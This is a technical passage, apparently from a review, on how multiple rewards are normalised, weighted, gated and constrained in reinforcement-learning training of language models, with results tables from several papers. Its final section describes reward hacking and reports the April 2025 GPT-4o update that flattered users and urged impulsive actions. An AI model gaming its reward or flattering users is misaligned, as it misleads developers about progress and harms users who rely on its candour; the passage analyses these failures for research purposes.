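Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with Qwen2.5 models, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs on the function-calling benchmark BFCL v3:

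| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO, mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's accuracy gains over GRPO are small, at 2.6 and 1.7 points. In mathematics, training rewarded correct answers and responses under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It had fewer responses over the limit in all fifteen.

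GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy, while GRPO reduced it. GDPO also cut the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. Both methods lowered the AIME accuracy of the other two models, but GDPO lowered it less.

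On coding tasks with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for brevity, GDPO raised pass rates by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for running without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

An experiment by another team supports normalising each reward separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines an answer-clustering and format reward with a measure of the model's certainty. With separate normalisation, accuracy held its peak through training, reaching 73.0% on GSM8K, whereas it peaked early and then declined when the rewards were summed before normalisation.

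### Where GDPO falls short

For the worked group, GDPO's first two steps are the same standardise-and-add calculation that gave (0.32, 0.84, −0.58, −0.58). The batch step subtracts one number from every sum and divides by another, so it can't change how the answers rank. GDPO therefore corrects the scale of the preference scores but still gives the highest score to the second answer, which is wrong.

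*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, raises the same problem about safety. If safety is one of five separately normalised rewards, a response with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage by doing well on the other four. GDPO penalises rare violations heavily, but the penalty per response shrinks as violations become more common. A violating response's safety score standardises to −3.87 if it is the only violation among 16 responses, but to −1 if eight of the 16 violate the rule.

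Opposite rewards can also cancel out. If three responses get (1, 1, 0) on one binary reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, the standardised scores are exact opposites, so GDPO with equal weights gives every response an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues use this case as an example of GDPO preserving a useful signal, but each reward's signal is lost when the standardised scores are added.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of annotated run logs, describes four GDPO variants, none of which beat the baseline. It attributes the failure of the plain version, which used five rewards, to the extra rewards diluting the correctness signal. The logs are weak evidence about the formula itself, because one variant ran out of memory and another was unstable. Still, some dilution is to be expected, because standardising gives a minor style reward as much spread as correctness unless the weights compensate.

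A rival method provides a more systematic comparison. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models with seven rewards, including syntax, successful execution, passing every test, and speed. These are average pass rates on four coding benchmarks:

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
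| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO tied with GRPO on the three smaller models and beat it by 1.6 points on the largest. Researchers proposing an alternative to GDPO have little incentive to tune it well, but the result suggests that GDPO's advantage depends on the task and the rewards.

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the denominator, which becomes the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards. Hu and colleagues argue that agreement between rewards should affect the size of an update, and that a reward with large values shouldn't dominate that adjustment. In the worked group, the correlation between the two signals is −0.82, so the denominator is $\sqrt{1+1-2\times0.82}$, or about 0.61. The advantages become −2.06 for the right answer and +2.89 for the polished wrong one. Because the numerator is unchanged,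 CorrGRPO makes the same mistake as the raw sum, and more strongly. The paper's coding rewards mostly build on each other (a program must compile before it can pass tests), so they probably conflict less often.

### Comparing prompts with each other

Normalisation also affects how strongly each prompt influences the policy. Suppose a verifier scores two answers to a mathematics problem 0 and 1, and a preference model scores two replies to a chat request 0.50 and 0.51. In groups of two, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, so both pairs become −1 and +1. The 0.01 difference between the chat replies then carries as much weight in the policy update as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

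The small constant in the denominator barely shrinks the chat advantages. *MemCalib* (2026) sets it to 0.000001 in its version of GRPO, which would reduce them only to ±0.9998.

Larger groups have the same weakness, because dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ weights each prompt by $1/\sigma$. This can be useful when every prompt has the same kind of reward, according to *Plan-R1* (2025), but it distorts training when reward scales are set to reflect priorities. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update that rises as a group's reward variance falls. If a judge's scores shift by 0.02 between runs, the order of 0.50 and 0.51 is nearly random, but GRPO still applies that ranking at full strength.

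Standardising also affects purely binary rewards. The standard deviation is 0.24 if one of 16 answers is right and 0.5 if eight are. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore roughly doubles the influence of very hard and very easy problems relative to moderate ones. Liu and colleagues note that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division to avoid this bias.

### Subtracting only the mean

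With the mean-only advantages of *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Kimi K2*, the mathematics answers get ±0.5 and the chat replies ±0.005, so a near tie has almost no effect. But now the raw scale of each grader decides how much its tasks influence the policy. Suppose the same preference model gives another pair of chat replies 2 and 6:

| Normalisation | Mathematics, scores 0 and 1 | Chat, scores 0.50 and 0.51 | Chat, scores 2 and 6 |
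|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract group mean, divide by group deviation | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Subtract group mean only | ±0.5 | ±0.005 | ±2 |
| Subtract group mean, divide by one deviation for the batch | ±0.42 | ±0.004 | ±1.68 |
| Subtract group mean, divide by one deviation for each grader | ±1 | ±0.004 | ±1.41 |

If we only subtract the mean, the clear preference in chat counts four times as much in the update as a right answer in mathematics. A preference model with scores ten times as large would make it count 40 times as much, even if it ranked every response identically. In *Kimi K2*'s loss, the scale also affects the target for each response's new probability. If $\tau$ were 0.5 (an invented value, as before), the target would be the old probability multiplied by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, about 2.7, for the right answer and by $e^{2/0.5}$, about 55, for the better chat reply.

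Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports the scales of its judges' scores, so outsiders cannot work out how much each kind of task contributed to the policy. A developer who subtracts only the mean in effect weights the tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

In the tool-calling experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the division learned to make correct calls about as well as with GRPO but never produced the required format. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that removing the division makes training unstable, but a simpler possible explanation is the difference in reward scales. Correctness could vary by six points and format by only one, so a group whose responses differed only in format produced a much weaker update than a group whose responses differed in correctness. The division would have made the two updates equally strong. Repeating the run with correctness rescaled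 to between 0 and 1 would test this explanation. The failure is unlikely to be general, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have both trained large models with the mean alone.

Subtracting only the mean to compute advantages is safer when rewards are bounded. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) does this for creative writing, but replaces absolute scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If a judge ranked the four responses in the worked example as the preference model did and broke the tie, the win rates would be 0, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Their standard deviation is 0.37, close to the verifier's 0.43, so a writing prompt would carry about as much weight as a mathematics problem.

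Win rates discard the size of quality differences but keep some information about how consistently the judge ranks the responses. With 16 responses, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.31 if the judge is perfectly consistent, and about 0.13 if the responses are so similar that every verdict is random. Near ties therefore produce a training signal less than half as strong as clear rankings do, whereas standardising the win rates would make the two signals equally strong.

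GOPO goes further by using only the rank order of the preference scores within a group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this choice by noting that a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference for some responses and mean nothing for others. However, ranking puts two nearly identical replies a full rank apart, so GOPO brings back the problem with scores of 0.50 and 0.51.

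### Normalising across the batch

Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch controls the overall size of the update while keeping the relative strength of different groups. In the table, this leaves the near tie with almost no influence, but the clear chat preference still has four times the force of the mathematics answer because both are divided by the same number. A preference model with widely spread scores would also shrink the mathematics updates by increasing the shared standard deviation.

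Dividing each grader's scores by a single standard deviation, computed across that grader's prompts, avoids both problems. It puts the verifier and the preference model on a comparable scale and preserves differences between prompts scored by the same grader. If a grader scores only two or three prompts in a batch, however, the estimate would be erratic, and a running average over many steps would be steadier.

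GDPO's batch step has a more limited effect, because GDPO has already standardised every reward within its group. A near tie of 0.50 and 0.51 has already become ±1, and dividing by a batch-wide number can't restore the original gap. Subtracting the batch mean also has no effect, because the sums in each group already average zero. *MemCalib* omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which gives the same result.

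### When every verifier score is equal

If all four answers in the worked group had been wrong, the verifier scores would have been (0, 0, 0, 0), and a verifier-only run would learn nothing from the prompt. Once a preference model joins in, it alone decides the direction of the update, and the normalisation decides the strength. With the same preference scores of (2, 6, 4, 4), the first two responses get these advantages, and the other two get zero:

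| Reward | With division by the group's deviation | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Raw sum | −1.41, +1.41 | −2, +2 |
| HERO, $\alpha=0.05$ | −1.41, +1.41 | −0.05, +0.05 |

GDPO also gives ±1.41 before its batch step. HERO's narrow range doesn't limit the preference model's influence here if the update divides by the standard deviation, because the division stretches a spread of 0.1 back to full size. The policy then learns from the preference model as strongly as if there were no verifier. If the update only subtracts the mean, the same group affects the policy one fortieth as strongly as it would with the raw sum.

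The appropriate strength of the update depends on why the scores are equal. If every answer is right, ranking them by clarity is fairly safe because no wrong answer can be ranked first. If the verifier marks every answer wrong, the preference model may reward progress towards a solution or an answer rejected for its format, but it may also reward a persuasive wrong answer.

Tao and colleagues found that preference scores helped more among rejected answers than among accepted ones. Using them only among rejected answers gave 61.4 on the easy-to-verify tests and 68.4 on the hard ones. The comparison run, which apparently used them only among accepted answers, scored 59.4 and 62.2. When they trained on hard-to-verify problems, where the verifier probably rejected whole groups more often, the verifier-only policy scored 47.4 on the easy tests, slightly below its starting point of 48.2. HERO reached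 56.8, only 1.7 points above the preference model alone, as one would expect if the preference model supplied most of the signal.

A pipeline can also discard such groups. Liu and colleagues did this in their mathematics runs with dynamic sampling, which drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and replaces them with others. This prevents preference scores from being the only source of reward differences in these groups, but the computation used to generate the discarded responses is wasted, and the policy gets no training signal from problems it can't yet solve.

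## Weights, gates and constraints

Even after normalising two signals to the same scale, a developer has to decide how much a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. The answer depends on what the output is for. A gracious tone may make up for a refund letter running ten words over its limit, but not if the letter has to fit a form that cuts off the extra words.

### Four rules applied to two letters

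Let $v$ be the share of checks that a reply passes and $q$ its quality score, both between 0 and 1. Most published ways of combining them are versions of four rules:

- *Weighted sum*: $R = w\,v + (1-w)\,q$. Either signal can make up for the other at a fixed rate.
- *Gate*: $R = q$ if the reply passes every check, and $R = 0$ otherwise.
- *Strict priority*: $R = v + \epsilon q$, with $\epsilon$ smaller than the smallest possible gap between two values of $v$. Quality only decides between replies that pass equally many checks.
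- *Constraint with a threshold*: maximise the average of $q$ while at least a share $c$ of all replies pass every check. A common method uses the reward $R = q + \lambda p$, where $p$ is 1 for a reply that passes everything and 0 for any other. After each step, the training code sets $\lambda$ to $\max(0, \lambda + \eta(c - \bar p))$, where $\bar p$ is the current pass rate and $\eta$ a step size.

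Suppose three checks test whether a reply to the refund request is in French, is under 150 words, and uses the right clause. Reply F passes all three but is curt ($v=1$, $q=0.3$). Reply G is gracious but has 160 words ($v=0.67$, $q=0.9$). In a second case, neither reply passes all three. F has 152 words ($v=0.67$), and G has 160 words and is in English ($v=0.33$). These scores are invented.

| Rule | F passes, G breaks one check | Winner | F breaks one check, G breaks two | Winner |
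|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w=0.5$ | 0.65, 0.78 | G | 0.48, 0.62 | G |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.8$ | 0.86, 0.71 | F | 0.59, 0.45 | F |
| Gate | 0.30, 0 | F | 0, 0 | None |
| Strict priority, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 1.03, 0.76 | F | 0.70, 0.42 | F |
| Constraint, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.50, 0.90 | G | 0.30, 0.90 | G |
| Constraint, $\lambda=1$ | 1.30, 0.90 | F | 0.30, 0.90 | G |

Under the weighted sum, the winner changes at $w=0.64$. Under the constraint, the winner in the first case changes at $\lambda=0.6$, and $\lambda$ depends on how often the policy's other replies comply. If the target is 95% and only 90% of replies comply, $\lambda$ rises until replies like F win. If 98% comply, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can again write an occasional long letter.

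The second case shows the main weakness of a gate: it treats all failures alike. A policy that rarely passes every check gets almost no signal about which failures are closer to success. The constraint has a related fault here, because $p$ is 0 for both replies and only quality determines which one scores higher. Strict priority avoids both problems, and HERO uses a version of it by giving accepted and rejected answers separate score ranges.

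A large enough weight can also give one component of a weighted sum strict priority over the others. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 1.0 to the reward when a response is correctly formatted, and its quality score runs from 0 to 1, so the worst well-formatted response earns at least as much as the best badly formatted one.

When the training code standardises each reward before weighting it, as in the version of GDPO that *JudgePanel* (2026) uses to train a judge, each weight applies to standard deviations of the reward rather than to its raw units. The weights are fixed, but the amount of one reward needed to offset a loss in another changes from group to group, just as GDPO's penalty for a safety violation depends on how common violations are.

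### A gate in current use

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gates the reward by type of criterion. The models that write its rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional and give it a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is

$$R = m \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

where $\tilde s_k$ is the rescaled score on criterion $k$. The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more essential scores are at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise it is 1. A response can therefore get away with one partly met essential criterion, but not two. Repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length also reduce the reward to 0.

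The rescaling makes this gate stricter than it seems. Some verifiers give graded scores, such as text similarity, and a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. To separate such responses, the training code rescales the scores within each group. If all of them are above a threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. For example, if the scores on an essential criterion run from 0.91 to 0.99, a response with 0.98 gets 0.94, which counts as partly met. If the same happens on another essential criterion, the published formula gives that response a reward of 0, even though its original scores were within 0.01 of the best on both. This can only happen when a prompt has two graded essential criteria, which is probably uncommon because the prompts used to train the judge averaged about three criteria each.

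A gate also magnifies grading errors. The trained judge in this method scored 95.0% of criteria correctly on held-out data, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. An error on one criterion shifts a weighted sum by that criterion's share, whereas an error on an essential criterion used as a gate can reduce a good response's reward to zero or let a bad response pass. Gates therefore suit checks that are nearly always right, such as a word count.

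A weighted sum can let high quality outweigh broken rules even when the checks are perfect. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* measured how often this happens by sampling 16 responses to each of 100 prompts with explicit constraints and scoring them repeatedly, with and without the score from the checking programs. Without that score, the reward ranked a response that met fewer constraints above one that met more in 14.8% of cases. With it, the rate fell to 3.1%. Giving constraints strict priority would have reduced the rate to zero, but it would have ignored quality whenever two responses met different numbers of constraints.

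The programs also made the training signal steadier. When the researchers rescored the same responses, the sign of a response's advantage changed 11.8% of the time with the programs and 18.6% without them.

### Precedents from 2023 and 2024

Developers were combining rewards in these ways before general RL stages took their current form. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one preference model for safety and another for helpfulness, and switched between their scores $R_s$ and $R_h$:

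$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is a backup for prompts without a tag. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scores above the threshold, it receives its full helpfulness score.

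The switch doesn't give safety strict priority either. On an untagged prompt, a flagged response is rewarded with its safety score, which could be 0.14. A safe but useless response might get 0.05 for helpfulness, so the unsafe one would get a higher reward. The final Llama 2 model won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge, but this result reflects the whole training recipe and is weak evidence about the switch.

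Later systems still used separate models for helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on Llama 3 70B and a safety model built on Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-R1 also chose between helpfulness and safety rewards based on the prompt, but its published reward has no safety check for prompts in the helpfulness dataset.

OpenAI added the signals together instead. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

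$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{preference model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

They fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For a request that the model should refuse, they generated replies whose correct ranking they knew in advance: a good refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and a reply with the forbidden content. They then fitted $w$ so that the total reward ranked such replies correctly. Fitting also handles the preference model's arbitrary scale, because the rules must outweigh whatever reward it gives to fluent but harmful answers. A preference model with a different scale would presumably need new weights.

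Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 replies to tune the grader's prompts and used about 6,700 safety-related conversations in RL. The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness data alone. Safety was about as good as with human feedback, so the gain over that baseline came mostly from refusing fewer harmless requests. Accuracy on the propositions rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest. Later rubric rewards extend the approach to criteria written for each prompt, but a person or a model usually sets the weights by judgement rather than fitting them as Mu and colleagues did.

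Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), also from 2024, treats the checks as constraints. A "mixture of judges", some of them rules and some language models, decides whether a response complies. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which builds on CGPO, gives the problem for a single task as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big((x,y)\in\Sigma\big) > 0, \quad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \text{KL}_{\max}$$

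where $\Sigma$ is the set of prompt-response pairs that satisfy every constraint, and the last condition caps how far the policy may drift from its starting point. As printed, a policy could meet the first condition by complying once in a million responses. The intended requirement is presumably a probability at or near 1.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that CGPO improves on standard RLHF algorithms by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard. These figures don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because CGPO also adds a DPO warm-up and uses several reward models and judges, which takes more computation. Kimi K2.5's Toggle, a more recent threshold rule, enforces the token budget only on problems where the policy is already accurate enough.

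Adding the rewards together, the simplest way to combine them, worked worst. In Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI added a preference model's scores to verifiable rewards and found that the verifiable rewards worked better alone. Tao and colleagues got a fairly similar result with a raw weighted sum, which barely beat the verifier even at the best weight.

### Changing the weights during training

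A weight can also change as the policy improves. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combines a rubric score, a score from checking programs and an overall rating, and lowers the weight of the overall rating during training:

$$\alpha_t = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{800}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the training step, and the runs last about 800 steps. On a prompt with hard constraints, each of the three scores starts with a third of the reward, and the rubric and the programs end with half each. Breaking one of three constraints therefore lowers the reward by 0.11 at the start and 0.17 at the end. Breaking a prompt's only constraint lowers it three times as much, by 0.33 at the start and 0.5 at the end.

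The researchers justify the schedule by saying that early responses differ a lot in overall quality, whereas later ones are too similar for an overall rating to separate them. But a rating that is the same for every response in a group cancels out of the advantages. The schedule can only help if the late ratings still differ and the differences are mostly noise, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

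All four policies improved on all five benchmarks:

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 | 13.4 → 21.3 | 2.7 → 4.1 | 37.8 → 44.9 | 50.4 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 | 14.7 → 22.0 | 59.4 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 76.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 | 50.8 → 57.3 | 28.3 → 47.8 | 80.4 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 81.4 |
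| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 | 35.9 → 39.3 | 30.6 → 38.5 | 77.3 → 82.6 | 74.4 → 79.2 |

These runs don't show whether the schedule helped, because the researchers didn't compare it with a constant weight or any other schedule. An ablation on the 7-billion-parameter policy gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. It kept the data and training budget fixed and changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
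|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Off-the-shelf preference model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall rating to the rubric gained 1.0 and 0.5 points, so exactly how the rating's weight changes probably matters little, at least for this policy. The programs added 3.5 points on IFEval, which tests the kind of constraint they check. The preference model alone did well on writing but slightly lowered instruction following, so no single weight on it would have replaced the programs.

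On fixed responses, the overall rating looked far more valuable than the programs. Adding the rating to the rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 77.0 to 84.7, and then adding the programs raised it by only another 0.4. A developer who tuned the weights on that benchmark would have given the rating too much weight for training and the programs too little.

DeepSeek-R1's late preference phase is a schedule in the opposite direction. Both schedules limit how long the policy trains against a holistic score.

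### Weights computed from each group

Shen and colleagues set new weights for the criteria with every group of responses. A judge compares each pair of responses on each criterion, which gives every response a win rate per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if its win rates vary more, and less if they rise and fall together with those on other criteria. The method then mixes these weights with the importance a model assigned to each criterion when it wrote the rubric.

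The formula could favour the least reliable criterion. It gives more weight to a criterion whose win rates vary and are unrelated to those on the other criteria, and win rates will have both properties if the judge is guessing. The assigned importance limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

The reward isn't a weighted average. For each response, the code measures the distance $D^+$ to an ideal that combines the group's best result on every criterion, and the distance $D^-$ to a matching worst case:

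$$R = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

Shen and colleagues object to averaging scores across criteria because a gain on one criterion can cancel a loss on another. In one group of eight responses, a weighted average scored one response above another (0.670 to 0.623), while the distance rule reversed their order (0.607 to 0.669).

The distance rule still lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, at a rate that varies with the scores. With two equally weighted criteria scored from 0 to 1, responses at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) have the same average, but the distance rule gives the lopsided one 0.57 and the balanced one 0.60. At (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4), the lopsided response scores higher, with 0.43 against 0.40. The rule favours balance only among good responses, and it doesn't protect against failure on an essential criterion as a gate does. It also squares the weights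 inside the distances, so doubling a criterion's weight quadruples its contribution to the squared distance.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results on four open-ended benchmarks:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Weighted average in place of distances | 59.83 |
| Importance weights only | 60.24 |
| Fixed mixture, 10% group-based weights | 61.47 |
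| Fixed mixture, 30% group-based weights | 61.60 |
| Fixed mixture, 50% group-based weights | 62.04 |
| Product of the two kinds of weight | 59.98 |
| Full method on separate scores, without pairwise comparison | 57.86 |

Changing the mixture from 10% to 50% moved the average by only 0.6 points. Replacing the distances with a weighted average lowered it by 3.2 points, and removing pairwise comparison lowered it by 5.2. The quality of the judgements therefore mattered more than the rule for combining them, and the rule mattered more than the exact coefficient. However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged both the training responses and the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to that model's preferences.

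Pairwise judging also takes a lot of compute. The full method made 112 judge calls per group of eight responses and used 2.0 billion judge tokens over the run, compared with eight calls and 0.07 billion tokens for scoring each response once. A variant that judges all criteria in one call per pair used 0.52 billion tokens and averaged 62.23.

Other adaptive methods from 2026 did less well in the same comparison. SAW, which sets weights by how much each reward varies across a batch, averaged 57.42. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses, averaged 52.98, and AMRP, which gives more weight to dimensions that lag behind, averaged 52.21. Plain GRPO with a single overall score averaged 54.77. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, all three adaptive methods did worse than plain GRPO. Shen and colleagues adapted these methods to their own task, so the originals might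 do better, but adaptive weights don't always improve on a single overall score.

### Weights that no formula shows

The reward formula covers only the trade-offs within a prompt. Across a whole run, the pull of a task $t$ on the policy is very roughly proportional to

$$n_t \times u_t \times \bar a_t \times \ell_t$$

where $n_t$ is the number of prompts for the task, $u_t$ is the share of its groups in which the rewards differ, $\bar a_t$ is the typical size of the advantages in those groups, and $\ell_t$ is the extra weight that the loss gives to long responses.

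The share of prompts is the most direct of these. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* trained on about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, 5,000 writing prompts and 3,000 decision-support prompts. Its checking programs have a nominal weight of a third to a half, but only on prompts with explicit constraints. If those are mainly the instruction-following prompts, the programs' average weight across all prompts is 13% to 19%.

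Groups whose responses all receive the same score change the balance between tasks during training. Suppose a run has equal numbers of mathematics and writing prompts. A verifier gives tied scores in 40% of the mathematics groups, while the continuous scores for writing almost never tie. Writing then supplies 62.5% of the useful groups. If the policy masters the mathematics, so that 80% of those groups tie, writing's share rises to 83%, although nobody has changed a weight. The same drift occurs if the pipeline discards tied groups and replaces them at random from the whole pool. Replacing each one with another prompt from the same task prevents it.

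Larger groups also shift the balance towards hard problems. If the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 34% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. If it solves a problem half the time, groups of either size nearly always contain both.

The effect of response length depends on how the training code averages over tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* divides by the total number of tokens in a group, so longer responses carry more weight within their group, but every prompt has the same total weight. Dr. GRPO, as Shen and colleagues implement it, sums the token losses and divides by a fixed number, so a 6,000-token mathematics solution contributes 30 times as many terms as a 200-token refund letter.

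Filtering the data before training can change the mixture as much as a deliberate choice would. The Robust Rubric Rewards team sampled eight responses per prompt from the starting model and kept only prompts on which at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion:

| Dataset | Prompts before filtering | Prompts kept | Share of all prompts before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
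| ViRL | 38,870 | 9,551 | 19% | 10% |
| OpenMMR | 74,145 | 26,070 | 36% | 29% |
| DeepVision | 92,491 | 55,550 | 45% | 61% |

The team trained on each dataset separately, so the shares describe what would happen if a developer pooled them. The easiest dataset would lose nearly half its share.

The separate runs allow a comparison between changing the data and changing the reward. Ordinary RLVR averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 over 15 benchmarks after training on the three datasets. This range of 1.0 points is comparable to the gain from the rubric reward on the same data. The data sometimes mattered more on individual benchmarks. On We-Math, a test of visual mathematics, RLVR scored 67.3 after training on OpenMMR and 72.9 after training on DeepVision.

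A constant that multiplies every reward also acts as a weight, because it changes how much the rewards count relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. After subtracting the group mean, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* multiplies every advantage by 6, which has the same effect as dividing by a standard deviation of 0.17. Meta rescaled Llama 2's final reward scores partly to balance them against the same kind of penalty.

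Developers set most of the visible weights by hand or let the model that writes the rubric assign them, often on a scale from 1 to 3. The evidence suggests that small changes to these weights seldom matter much. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics did no better with importance labels than without them, and Shen and colleagues' fixed mixtures stayed within 0.6 points of each other. Larger changes can matter more: when Tao and colleagues raised the verifier's weight in a raw sum from 0.5 to 0.9, the score on easily verified mathematics fell by 2.8 points. Most of these comparisons rest on one policy and one benchmark average, which can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. Developers would learn more about a weight's effect by tracking each signal separately, including the pass rate on every hard check, than by tracking the total reward.

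## When reward types pull against each other

If one tracked score falls while the total reward rises, any of three conflicts may be the cause:

- In a *ranking conflict*, two graders order the same responses differently. For the refund request, the preference model put letter E above letter D, and the reference-based judge put D above E.
- In *task interference*, training on one task changes parameters that another task depends on. Essays improve and algebra gets worse, even though no response ever receives two scores.
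- In *reward hacking*, the policy moves towards whichever points are easiest to collect, so the reward rises without a matching improvement in the responses.

A ranking conflict requires deciding which grader takes priority, since both may be measuring something worthwhile. Interference requires a change to the training procedure, and reward hacking requires a better grader or a shorter run.

### A test for telling them apart

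Three measurements can separate these causes:

1. *Compare the rankings before training.* Sample groups of responses from the starting policy, score them with both graders, and count the pairs that the graders order differently. A group of 16 has 120 pairs. If the graders disagree on 40 of them, the conflict existed before any training.
2. *Remove the other task.* Repeat the run without the suspected task's prompts, keeping the number of prompts from the damaged task the same. If the damaged task's score recovers, the cause was interference.
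3. *Add an independent grader.* Have people, or a stronger judge that played no part in training, score responses from successive checkpoints on the kind of prompt that the reward covers. If the reward keeps rising while the independent score falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward.

More than one result can be positive at the same time. For example, a ranking conflict often gives the policy something to exploit, because the responses that the two graders rank differently include those that one of them overrates.

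### A ranking conflict: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to the addition of a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

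Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. The ratings reduce that lead by 0.2, and another change reduces it by a further 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

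OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights or scores, so outsiders can't check it. The account fits a ranking conflict better than a faulty grader. Users did like the agreeable replies, at least when they rated them, so the new signal was probably measuring their approval fairly well. OpenAI's mistake was to give that approval too much influence. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

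Before release, OpenAI ran the following checks:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers tried the model by hand. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for.
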